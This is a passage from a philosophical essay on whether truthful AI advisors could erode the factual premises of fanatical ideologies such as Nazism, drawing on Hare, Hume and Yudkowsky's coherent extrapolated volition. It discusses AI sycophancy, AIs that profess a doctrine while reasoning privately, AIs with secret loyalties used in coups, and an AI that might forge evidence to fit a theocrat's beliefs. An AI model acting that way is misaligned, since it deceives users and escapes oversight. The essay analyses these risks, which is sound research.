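# Whether truthful AI advisors could erode the factual premises of fanatical ideologies

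## Which parts of a fanatical ideology facts can reach

Some rulers order mass killings because they believe a false claim, for example that a minority is plotting to destroy the nation. Such a ruler might stop if he learned that no plot existed. Others order them because they enjoy cruelty, and that motive doesn't depend on a factual mistake that an advisor could correct.

The difference matters because rulers may come to consult AI systems as they now consult ministers, scientists and spies. Human advisors often have reason to lie to a dictator. An AI might have more information than any of them and no career to protect. If it told a fanatical ruler the truth, he might change his mind, or he might reject the truth and demand an AI that affirms his doctrine. His response would depend partly on how much of the doctrine consists of claims that evidence can test.

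### Three traits

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) identifies three traits shared by Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism. Followers are absolutely certain of the doctrine's claims about what is true and what is right. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". They also accept any means, including mass violence. Below, "fanatical ideology" means a doctrine with all three traits.

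The authors count fanatical ideologies as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800. They attribute about 174 million deaths to fanatical regimes and movements, or 69% of the total in the episodes they classified. They say that they are not historians and that several of their classifications are debatable.

Followers often place their certainty in an authority rather than in particular claims. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer is always right. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan describing its leadership as an organization that cannot make mistakes. Someone who thinks this way has little use for evidence about race or harvests, because the leader tells him what to believe. But if Hitler had changed his mind on some point, Hess's rule would have obliged the party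 to follow him, which is one reason to ask about the ruler's beliefs in particular.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a person may have one without the others. Althaus and colleagues describe a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi". A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them as evidence comes in, so this Nazi lacks absolute certainty and is open to changing his mind. He is about as receptive a listener as an honest advisor could hope for, but even he would revise only the beliefs that evidence bears on, and much of Nazism was not made up of such beliefs.

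### What Nazis believed and what they wanted

A fanatical ideology can include three kinds of premise, as well as terminal preferences. A *factual premise* is a claim about the world that the ideology relies on and that evidence could show to be false. An *untestable premise* is a claim that no available evidence could settle, such as one about the afterlife. A *moral premise* is a claim about what is right or what people deserve. Unlike these claims, a *terminal preference* is something a person wants for its own sake.

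| What a committed Nazi believed or wanted | Kind | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jews and socialists betrayed an undefeated German army in 1918 | Factual premise | Refute it: in September 1918 the army's own commanders told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice |
| Jews are a separate biological race with harmful inborn traits | Factual premise | Refute it, through the study of human descent and heredity |
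| Providence has chosen Hitler to lead Germany | Untestable premise | Nothing decisive, since a believer can read defeat as a trial |
| Enemies of the nation deserve to die | Moral premise | Show that a particular person is no enemy, but not that enemies should live |
| A world without Jews, as an end in itself | Terminal preference | Nothing, unless the wish turns out to depend on a belief |

Words such as "subhuman" combine a factual claim about ability or descent with a moral claim about how to treat people, so an advisor would have to separate them. Genetic evidence can refute the factual claim, but someone could know everything about genes and still believe that less able people have no right to live.

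Arguments for killing combine factual and moral premises. For example, someone might argue that Jews caused Germany's defeat in 1918, that whoever causes the nation's defeat deserves death, and that Jews therefore deserve death. A person who stops believing the false factual premise can no longer reach the conclusion this way, even if he keeps the moral premise. Learning the truth about the defeat could therefore, in principle, save lives without changing anyone's morals.

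In practice, a believer who gives up the betrayal claim may fall back on race or another argument for the same conclusion. The claim may also never have motivated him. Althaus and colleagues note that an ideology can let people satisfy sadistic preferences while still seeing themselves as virtuous. For someone like that, the factual premise is an excuse, and he can find another. They also think that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strongly elevated "dark" traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, so it would be too simple to explain Hitler or Stalin by mistaken beliefs alone.

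Sadism, a terminal preference for the suffering of others, seems the clearest case in which facts are useless, though even that is open to some dispute. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) considers what a dictator would want after learning and reflecting as much as he liked. One reader commented that a sadist really wants the good feeling he gets from power over others, and would probably stop if cruelty began to feel awful. Someone replied that this reasoning would turn every preference into a preference for enjoyment. A ruler who wants only the feeling might be interested in a harmless way to get it, but one who wants the suffering itself would not.

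A preference that began as a conclusion from a belief can also outlast the belief. Another commenter on the same essay considered a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If he wants this only because God wants it, he should stop wanting it when he stops believing in God. But he may have come to see hell as part of a just world, and then the wish would survive. The essay argued that hardly anyone with full knowledge of the world would still believe in such things. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the commenter's point, because such a wish no longer depends on the belief. The philosopher R. M. Hare went further and imagined a Nazi who would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish.

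Some survey evidence supports the commenter. Althaus and colleagues asked adults in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only respondents who agreed, who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and who thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved unbearable pain without end. Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers class the UK and China as majority atheist or agnostic, so the wish for eternal punishment does not seem to require belief in a God who punishes. The survey is weak evidence of what anyone would do, because the question was a strange hypothetical, the respondents came from online panels, many contradicted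 themselves, and only 1,084 of 3,082 passed the researchers' checks.

### A religious and a communist example

Members of the Islamic State (ISIS), which seized parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, believed that they would defeat the armies of "Rome" at the Syrian town of Dabiq and so begin the countdown to the apocalypse. The group spent resources on holding the town, which had little strategic value. The prediction of a battle is a factual premise, because the battle either takes place or does not, although a believer can keep postponing the date. The belief that God revealed the prophecy is untestable, and the belief that insufficiently pious Muslims deserve death is a moral premise. Some fighters presumably wanted the triumph of the faith for its own sake.

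An honest advisor could have told the ISIS leadership a lot about its military prospects. Althaus and colleagues put the group's budget at perhaps $2 billion, while the United States, which backed its opponents, spent hundreds of billions on its military. But the advisor could have said only that the evidence does not settle whether God wanted the war.

Communist rulers depended more heavily on claims that evidence can test. Mao's Great Leap Forward, the campaign that began in 1958 to rapidly transform Chinese farming and industry, relied on false theories of agriculture, and around 30 million people died in the famine that followed. The doctrine also included a moral premise, that class enemies deserve destruction. Some communists wanted a classless society for its own sake, while others wanted it as a means to prosperity, and only the second group had a reason to reconsider when prosperity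 did not come. The claim that history leads to communism is harder to classify, because evidence can test it only if someone attaches a date.

Althaus and colleagues leave the Great Leap famine out of their list of atrocities because they count only intentional deaths, which show what rulers want, and they judge that Mao did not intend the famine. But unintended deaths matter a great deal when asking whether honest advice could help, because a ruler who did not want them had a reason to listen to it.

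*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), an essay on what would happen if one person controlled an artificial superintelligence (ASI), puts much weight on deaths caused by rulers' ignorance. It estimates that famines from poor management killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did, though the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers did not want but found acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the 153 million deaths from mass violence that Althaus and colleagues attribute to totalitarian regimes, unless "malice" excludes most killing for a cause. Still, it is fairly safe to make the weaker claim that ignorance has killed tens of millions of people whom rulers had no wish to kill.

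### Truthful, affirming and obedient AI

A *truthful advisor* is an AI that tells its user what the evidence supports, even when the user does not want to hear it. An *affirming advisor* is an AI that someone has built or altered to endorse its owner's doctrine. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whom Althaus and colleagues quote, expects some people to want an affirming advisor to promote their religion, "not to help me question it or revise it or make it better."

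An AI advisor that affirmed a regime's doctrine could still be very capable. Fanatical regimes have long practised *compartmentalization*, accepting evidence where it is useful, as in weapons research, while shielding doctrine from it. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. Althaus and colleagues suggest that an AI serving such a regime might learn to do the same, professing the doctrine to its user while reasoning empirically in private.

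AI systems can also flatter a ruler without being ordered to. Developers train many models partly on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. This can lead to *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. So an ordinary commercial system might often affirm a ruler's views.

Neither term means the same as *intent alignment*, the property of an AI that tries to do what its user wants. An intent-aligned AI will give accurate information to a ruler who wants it, but it has reason to give vindication to a ruler who wants that instead, which Althaus and colleagues think is often a fanatic's deepest preference. Some proposals, known as *preference idealization*, would have an AI serve what the user would want after learning more and reflecting. A truthful advisor must keep to the evidence even when its user would prefer otherwise.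 It need not be benevolent, since it could refuse to lie to a dictator about his enemies and still help him find them.

### Four conditions for honest advice to work

For a truthful advisor to make a difference to what a fanatical ruler does, four things have to happen:

1. **Those who control the advisor must let it be honest.** This fails if the ruler or his officials have engineers train the doctrine into the system, or forbid it to discuss certain subjects.
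2. **The ruler must hear the advice.** This fails if he never asks, if he tells the AI to soften its answers, or if frightened subordinates stand between him and it.
3. **He must believe it.** This fails if he suspects that the AI serves its maker or a foreign enemy, or if he trusts a scripture or a party line above any evidence.
4. **His aims or his policies must change as a result.** This fails if he accepts the correction and finds another reason to do the same thing.

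The process fails if any one of the four conditions fails. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold about 24% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration. They also describe a single piece of advice, and a ruler who talks to an AI every day for decades gives it many more chances.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* gives reasons to hope that a ruler would hear the truth. It argues that a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to flatter him by accident, so he would have to request flattery. He would remember making that request, whereas ordinary self-deception is mostly unconscious. The paper accepts that he could blind himself deliberately, but considers this out of character for someone who has seized power. It also accepts that no amount of information would improve an extreme sadist.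 The argument's weak point is its assumption that the ruler would be embarrassed to request flattery, because a man who regards doubt as a sin could do so with a clear conscience.

To believe an advisor, a ruler also needs some way to check that it is honest. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, gave an example in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. If ChatGPT recommended a regulation that favoured OpenAI, its maker, a government would have grounds for suspicion even if the advice were sound. Shulman expects that people will be able to inspect and test AI systems more thoroughly than human advisors, but says that building trust in them may take a lot of work.

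The last condition mentions aims *or* policies because a policy can change while the aim behind it stays the same. Shulman's main illustration is the COVID-19 pandemic, in which honest AI advisors could have shown Donald Trump that faster vaccine trials would help his re-election. A leader can follow such advice without becoming a better person. A fanatical ruler might take it too, and stop a persecution because it was driving away his best scientists. But his followers might not let him stop. Extremists on their own side killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Yitzhak Rabin of Israel for making concessions. Accurate advice can also do harm when the aims stay the same. Nazi Germany drove out many of its leading physicists, and an advisor that had persuaded Hitler to keep them would have given him a better chance of building an atomic bomb.

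## Hare's Nazi: would a fully informed fanatic give up his aims?

If an AI advisor is free to be honest and a fanatical ruler believes it, would the ruler's aims change? R. M. Hare (1919–2002), a British moral philosopher, worked on a similar question for most of his career, and he had personal reasons to care about it. The Japanese army captured him at Singapore in 1942 and made him work on the railway from Siam into Burma. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes an unpublished paper from 1949–50 in which he imagined himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the Japanese commander not to send sick men out to the railway. He would show the commander, as vividly as he could, what each choice would bring about, and after that, Hare wrote, "I can only leave him to choose".

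A truthful advisor would be in much the same position as this interpreter. In his later books, Hare tried to show that the commander had less freedom than this if he wanted to claim that he was doing what he ought to do.

### The argument of *Freedom and Reason*

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare relied on two features of moral judgments. Moral judgments are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely says that a thing ought to happen wants it to happen and will act accordingly if he can. They are also universalizable, so someone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features, whoever is involved.

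Hare's simplest example concerned debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says only that he *will* imprison A, we may have no argument to offer him. If he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C ought to imprison him, and he presumably doesn't want that. Hare thought the argument still worked if B owed nothing, because B's principle also covers what should happen to him if he were ever in A's situation.

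The same reasoning applies to a Nazi:

1. The Nazi says that Jews ought to die, and means this as a moral judgment.
2. He must then accept that anyone who is Jewish ought to die.
3. That includes the Nazi himself, if he turned out to be Jewish.
4. Because moral judgments are prescriptive, accepting this means really wanting his own death in that case.
5. If he doesn't want it, he cannot sincerely make the judgment he began with.

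Hare suggested tricking the Nazi by telling him that his real parents and his wife's were Jews, and showing him convincing documents. Hare doubted that many Nazis would then volunteer their families for the camps. The next step would be to admit that the documents were forged and ask the Nazi whether he still holds his original views. A truthful advisor could not lie to him this way. It could only ask him to imagine being Jewish, and a man who feels sure of his ancestry can refuse to take the exercise seriously.

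Facts enter the argument at several points. If the Nazi says that Jews ought to die because they are less intelligent, an advisor can show him that they are not, and that his principle would condemn everyone of low intelligence, perhaps including some of his relatives. It can also tell him what happens to people in the camps. Hare thought that most Nazis would give way at some point, because they wanted to live and would not want to die because of who their parents were.

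A Nazi could try to escape this argument by adding exceptions. Hare insisted that a universal principle can be as detailed as one likes, provided that it names no individuals, so the Nazi could say that all Jews ought to die except those who have served the party. But he might have been a Jew who had not served the party, and his new principle would still condemn him.

The argument fails against a Nazi who answers that he should indeed die in that case. Hare called such a person a fanatic, meaning someone so committed to an ideal that he lets it override people's interests, including his own. *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), the book's chapter on fascism, sets a liberal against this opponent to find the limits of moral reasoning. Hare granted that the fanatic may make no mistake of logic or fact, though he thought such people rare. They are certainly rarer than fanatics in the sense used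 so far, because a suicide bomber accepts death as a hero of his cause, while Hare's fanatic has to accept it as one of the enemy.

*Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) objects that nothing in Hare's logic stops anyone from becoming a fanatic. Hare divided morality into questions of interests, where universalizability guides the answer, and questions of ideals, where a person ought to do whatever accords with his ideal. A Nazi who was losing the argument could therefore recast his hatred of Jews as an ideal, though he would have to hold that ideal sincerely, which Hare expected few to do.

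### The revision in *Moral Thinking*

Hare later decided that he had conceded too much. From 1972 onwards, and most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), he treated ideals as preferences. An ideal differs in content from a wish for food or safety, but its moral weight likewise depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. A Nazi who puts his ideal above the stronger wishes of his victims gives his own preference extra weight because it is his, and Hare held that universalizability rules this out.

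Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, explains Hare's method by asking whether a man called Fred ought to give money to Oxfam. Anyone who thinks he should has to imagine being in exactly Fred's position, with Fred's desires. Hare claimed that anyone who does this properly will acquire a new preference, as strong as Fred's, about what should happen if he were in that position. He then weighs the new preference against his original one, and the stronger determines what he can prescribe.

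Suppose the Nazi's wish for a certain man's death has a strength of 10 and the man's wish to live has a strength of 100. (The numbers are invented.) Once the Nazi has properly imagined being this man, he has a preference of strength 10 for the killing and one of strength 100 against it, so he can no longer sincerely say that the man ought to die.

To keep his aims, the Nazi would need a hatred stronger than his victims' combined wish to live. Hare accepted that his theory would support such a person's aims, but did not expect anyone to meet one. He thought most actual fanatics were "impure", his term for those who cannot or will not think the matter through. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that *Freedom and Reason* had allowed for moral disagreements that involved no mistake of fact or logic, and that *Moral Thinking* was meant to exclude them.

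Hare did allow that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by making no moral judgments. A ruler who kills people and says only that he wants to is not contradicting himself. Most fanatical rulers would be reluctant to take this position because they want to be in the right, but a sadist would have no such reason to avoid it.

### Whether understanding a victim makes anyone care

The revised argument depends largely on the claim that someone who fully understands another person's preference acquires a matching one. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, calls this the Knowledge Requirement and points out that Hare added it only in 1981, having previously claimed to need only the logic of moral words. Coetzee objects that it is incoherent to say that the person in the reversed position is still oneself. If Coetzee is right, the desires one finds there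 belong to someone else, and the argument doesn't explain why understanding them would motivate anyone to satisfy them. A Nazi might fully understand that a prisoner is desperate to live and still reply that this is the prisoner's concern.

Hare's answer depended on the meaning of the word "I". He argued that someone who thinks of a situation as one in which "I" would be suffering already sides to some extent with the sufferer's wishes. Someone who says "that would be me, but I don't care what happens to him" has not really thought of the sufferer as himself. Zeno Vendler objected that a fact about how the word "I" works doesn't show that there is some bare self that could have been anybody. Hare replied that "I might be Napoleon" is still true. He even held that he could consider being a stove or a mountain, though there would be no point, since he could not care what happened to him as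 a stove. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggests, more modestly, that a person can imagine what it was like to be Napoleon and so come to have mixed feelings about Waterloo. Mixed feelings might make a persecutor hesitate, but Hare needed a much stronger effect.

Even if Hare was right about "I", the new preference concerns only the case in which the Nazi himself is the victim. He can be certain that he would hate to die in a camp and still have no wish to spare anyone else. The requirement to judge like cases alike would extend his preference to other victims, but it applies to him only if he is making a moral judgment. So Hare did not think that information alone must motivate anyone to be kind. An advisor could supply the facts and help the ruler imagine being the victim, but the ruler would still have to want to do what he ought to do.

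The Nazi might also mean something different by "ought" than Hare does. Critics doubted that the meaning of a word could commit anyone to a particular ethics. Hare replied that people who change the meaning of their words change the question they are asking. That seems correct, but the Nazi may be content to ask a different question, such as what the good of the race requires.

Counting preferences also creates a problem. If only their strength and number matter, ten million people with a mild wish to be rid of a minority (strength 10 each) outweigh a hundred thousand victims with a strong wish to live (strength 100 each). Hare could have avoided this by ignoring wishes about other people's lives that never affect one's own experience, but he was inclined to count every preference. His usual reply to such examples was that in everyday life people should hold firmly to simple principles, such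 as never executing an innocent man to appease a mob, because people who work out each case afresh tend to deceive themselves. Bernard Williams, his former pupil, doubted that anyone could see a situation in terms of such a principle while regarding the principle as only a means to satisfying preferences. Hare compared doing both to a general thinking about tactics and the aim of the war at the same time.

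### Himmler and Huckleberry Finn

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, is a difficult case for Hare because he may have felt some of what Hare wanted Nazis to feel. Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), uses him to examine how sympathy, meaning any kind of fellow-feeling, relates to bad morality. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler said that most of them knew what it was to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and that enduring this and remaining decent had made them hard. Bennett thinks Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and believed it was his duty to overcome it. Bennett adds that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach cramps, which his masseur, Felix Kersten, blamed on an inner conflict.

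The evidence for Himmler's sympathy is thin. In the speech he was flattering men because he needed them to continue the killing, and historians treat Kersten's memoirs with caution. But the speech shows how an SS man could interpret any pity he felt as a weakness, and mastering it as an achievement. For someone who thinks like this, imagining himself in the victim's place may only confirm his belief that he is doing something difficult for a great cause.

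Hare could reply that a few pangs fall far short of feeling the victims' wishes at full strength. That may be true, but if the killing itself proves that the killer had not imagined enough, it is hard to see who could count as a counterexample. The claim would then be of little use for predicting what a ruler would do after a long talk with an honest advisor.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society, and his conscience tells him that he is doing wrong. He has no argument against it, but protects Jim anyway out of sympathy. A reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), reports Bennett's view that such a victory of sympathy over morality may be a good thing but is also a victory of irrationality over reason, and that sympathy can conflict with good moralities too. If Bennett is right, an advisor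 that dealt only in evidence and argument would not have provided the sympathy that saved Jim. It might even have strengthened Huck's belief that he was doing wrong by explaining the law on runaway slaves.

Bennett also says that when he calls a morality "bad", he can mean only that he deeply disapproves of its principles, and that he cannot prove his own are better. An advisor could prove to Himmler that there was no Jewish plot, but on Bennett's view it could not prove Himmler's principles wrong in the same way.

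### The sadist

Himmler presented the killing as a duty, but a sadist may not care whether he ought to make others suffer. If he makes no moral judgments, Hare's argument does not apply to him. Describing the victim's pain more vividly would not help either, because he enjoys the pain and might enjoy the description too.

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume gave a general reason to expect this when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Rønnow-Rasmussen takes the remark as perhaps the best-known expression of the idea that reason can assess desires for means but not desires for ends. Facts can show a belief to be false because a belief is supposed to match the world, but they can't contradict a desire, because a desire doesn't describe the world.

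Hume allowed that a desire can rest on a false belief. Williams later gave the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Once someone tells him, he no longer wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he still wants gin. On the Humean view, a Nazi who wants Jews dead only because he believes in a Jewish plot is like this man, and learning the truth would remove his wish to kill. If he wants a world without Jews as an end in itself, learning the truth need not affect that desire. The sadist also keeps his desire, unless it too depends on a false belief.

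But Hume's point is about logic, and a fact may weaken a desire without contradicting it. The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that rational preferences are those that remain after full exposure to logic and the facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy", and Hare adopted part of this idea. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him might lose his fear after enough accurate information about dogs. Some sadists might similarly lose their taste for cruelty, though others might not. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* doubts that anyone could determine what a person would want with unlimited information.

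Philosophers on the other side think that fully informed and fully rational people would converge on the same basic desires, and that cruelty would not be among them. One Kantian argument is that the sadist treats his own pain as a reason for others to stop hurting him and has no good ground for denying that his victim's pain is a reason too. A Humean can answer that the sadist can consistently want others to stop without thinking that they have any reason to. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when people say there is a reason to do something, they assume that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. He saw past moral agreement as grounds for hope but left open whether everyone would converge. Past agreement is ambiguous evidence, since it may come from upbringing or social pressure.

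If the convergence view is correct, a sadist who reasoned without error would give up his cruelty, and even the consistent fanatic Hare described in 1963 would give up his ideal. This would favour preference idealization, but it would be less helpful to an AI advisor, because a dictator can stop reflecting as soon as it becomes painful. Althaus and colleagues, however, expect that some fanatics and some malevolent people would endorse their existing values even on reflection. Neither side can settle the matter by observation, because nobody is fully informed.

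### People who want others to suffer because they deserve it

Dividing killers into those with false beliefs and those with cruel preferences leaves out people who think their enemies deserve to suffer. Retributivists think the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. Like sadists, they want suffering for its own sake, but they want it only for the guilty, so what they want also depends on who they believe is guilty.

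The six-country survey on eternal punishment by Althaus and colleagues gives some idea of how far such wishes can go. Besides the question about creating hell, they asked about two similar statements. The table gives the share of people who agreed with each one and also met the other two conditions described earlier. The researchers call this group "consistent and concerning".

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
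|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever" | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| "We should have a system" that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| "If I could create a system" of this kind, "I would" | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Agreement meant choosing at least 5 on a 7-point scale. Those who chose "Forever" as the length of the punishment could have chosen shorter options, including "Millions of years". More than half of the participants said that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said 7% or more.

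The wish for hell does not seem to be simply sadism, since its correlation with sadism was only 0.25. The researchers chose a sadism scale in which no items mention people deserving to suffer. Several items about fanaticism had slightly higher correlations with the wish for hell, from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the view that society should always make sure the respondent's core principles are followed, whether or not people agree with them. The correlation was 0.32 for the belief that some people, texts or traditions are always correct and should never be doubted.

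These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the variation in how people ranked on the hell question, so many of those who wanted hell were probably not especially sadistic. Careless answers would make the relationship look weaker than it is, while people who agree with whatever they read would make it look stronger.

The researchers also point out that the result depends heavily on which answers one counts. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Just 13% of the Pakistani respondents had passed the checks. The researchers suspect that many people answered quickly and read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

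They also suggest that some respondents may have seen hell as a deterrent. The belief that the threat of hell makes people behave better is a factual premise, so an advisor could discuss the evidence with those respondents. That evidence would not affect the moral premise of someone who wants hell because the wicked deserve it.

Facts about the causes of human behaviour might weaken a fanatic's desire for retribution. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky begins his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer horribly, but insists that he would never want to act on it. Althaus and colleagues attribute his attitude partly to what he knows about these causes. They reject retribution, partly because they think nobody has the kind of free will that could make suffering deserved. A ruler might be open to the same argument. But Sapolsky still has the fantasy despite what he knows, and philosophers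 still disagree about free will, so an honest advisor could not present the argument as settled.

An advisor could do more about the question of guilt. If a ruler wants to torture traitors, the advisor can show him that a particular prisoner betrayed nobody. The ruler then has a reason to let the prisoner go, if he cares whether people deserve their punishment. This works only where guilt depends on something the prisoner may not have done. Some fanatics think anyone who disagrees with their ideology deserves punishment, and most of the people they accuse of disagreeing really do.

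## A theocrat with a superintelligent advisor

Philosophers could only speculate about what Hare's fanatic would want if he were fully informed. Under preference idealization, an AI would predict those informed preferences and act on them instead of on his orders. If this worked for a dictator, he might do much less harm than he intended.

### Wanting the diamond and asking for the wrong box

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. A friend who knew this wouldn't just hand him box A. Yudkowsky calls what the man would choose if he knew where the diamond was his "volition". He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would wish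 for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

The last part of that phrase goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man decides to kill someone called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI could predict that the person he hopes to become would be horrified by the plan, so it would not count the killing as something he really wants. Some persecutors may be like this man. But the method depends on his disapproving of his own hatred, and the same process might make someone worse if he was proud of his hatred and wished he had more.

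Yudkowsky was wary of people who claim to know what others really want. He thought that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. But he held a powerful AI to a different standard. Suppose a genie warned a man that his wish was dangerous, then granted it when he told the genie to stop arguing. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between a death caused this way and one caused by a bullet. By that standard, it isn't enough for an AI to tell a dictator the truth and then obey him.

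Unlike an AI that advises one ruler, Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would combine the volitions of everyone alive and act mainly where they agreed. It also wouldn't give advice, because Yudkowsky thought people should work out their own philosophies and that a superintelligence arguing with them would do harm. The broader idea, preference idealization, can apply to a single person, as in the essay on Vladimir Putin's CEV.

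### Terrorists who build a superintelligence

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He expected most attempts to go wrong in a similar way, and he worried more about well-meaning researchers with venture capital, who would probably build one first.

He then supposed that the terrorists had solved the technical problems. They would have to be careful enough to check their work repeatedly and rational enough to find the errors in the existing literature. They would still want to destroy Israel and the United States. But they would also fear spoiling a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies, and know that they were not wise.

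One of the terrorists in Yudkowsky's thought experiment asks what advice would stop even an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't do it. The advice has to be acceptable to him while he is still wrong, in their view, about the most important things, and the best argument for it would be that he'd want the terrorists to follow it too. Yudkowsky thought they would tell such a programmer not to trust his present self, to have the AI work out what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the process, since they could hardly ask him to include only Muslims. The terrorists then take their own advice, confident that a better-informed humanity would accept Islam.

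If the technical problems are as hard as Yudkowsky believed, anyone who solves them must have been careful about technical matters. Moral caution doesn't follow from this, since a programmer can check every line of his code and never ask whether God really wrote his scripture. Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise. He wrote that, having postulated such extraordinary terrorists, he would "go one step further" and postulate that they had moral caution too.

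The plan also works better if the terrorists don't know how it will end. Yudkowsky discussed whether someone should look at the predicted outcome before the AI starts to act. If the terrorists looked, he wanted them to keep imagining Islam triumphant and not discover that everyone would end up an atheist, since that discovery might lead them to interfere. A truthful advisor could not help hide this from them. If one of the terrorists asked what he would believe at the end of the process, it would have to give its honest estimate, and he might well shut the project down.

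### Getting the technology without the humility

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that Yudkowsky's argument relies on a selection effect. It assumes that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence had to develop it, and that only humble people could. Fanatics could steal the technology or adapt someone else's. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union comprehensive designs for nuclear weapons during the Manhattan Project, and Stalin didn't have to become more open-minded to use them. Dictatorships can even more easily use very advanced open-source models once someone has released them, as Carl Shulman mentioned in the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours.

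Yudkowsky could reply that adapting an AI to a new doctrine is difficult, and that thieves who did it carelessly would still get tiny Qur'ans. That may be true of thieves who retrain the system, but others could steal an AI that already obeys its user and give it orders.

Someone could also take over an AI project from inside. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group might use AI to seize power, for instance by building systems with secret loyalties. Althaus and colleagues find such coups especially worrying because they could put fanatical or malevolent people in charge. The new ruler would control a system that other people had built, so its quality would be little evidence of his humility. He would also differ from a random member of the public in having been willing to overthrow a government.

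Forethought recommends that developers give their AIs principles that rule out helping with a coup, and that auditors look for hidden loyalties. These measures could keep a fanatic from taking power, but they would do less to keep his advisor honest once he ruled, because he could order engineers to retrain it. Shulman similarly said that it is little use for AI soldiers to refuse an illegal order if they let someone reprogram them.

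### The ruler in 2040

Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocratic state who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorism around the world. He has also allowed guards to rape female political prisoners before their execution, so that the women will be damned. What the AI would do for him depends on what it is aligned with. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six possibilities in 2020, and Althaus and colleagues group them into three.

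| What the AI follows | What it would do for the theocrat |
|---|---|
| His current wishes | Help him persecute people, and tell him the truth if that is what he wants |
| What he would want after learning and reflecting | Depends on whether learning would change him, and on how the process works |
| Principles that don't depend on the user | Depends on who chose them, since they could come from a holy book or *Mein Kampf* |

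The example is mainly about the second possibility. The AI has to infer what the theocrat wants deep down, and its main evidence is his life so far. He has put enforcing his own religious interpretation above everything else and has shown no sign of wanting to know whether it is correct. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his cherished beliefs are false, that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and that his enemies were largely right. Most people find it painful to admit much smaller mistakes. The example suggests that an AI with his best interests at heart might try to spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

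How it could do that would depend on the belief. If he believes that his faith will one day rule the earth, a superintelligence might be able to make it happen. People have tried to fulfil prophecies with far less power. Yigal Amir, who killed Yitzhak Rabin, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. But nobody can make a false belief about the past true, so the AI would have to forge evidence or keep the real evidence away from him.

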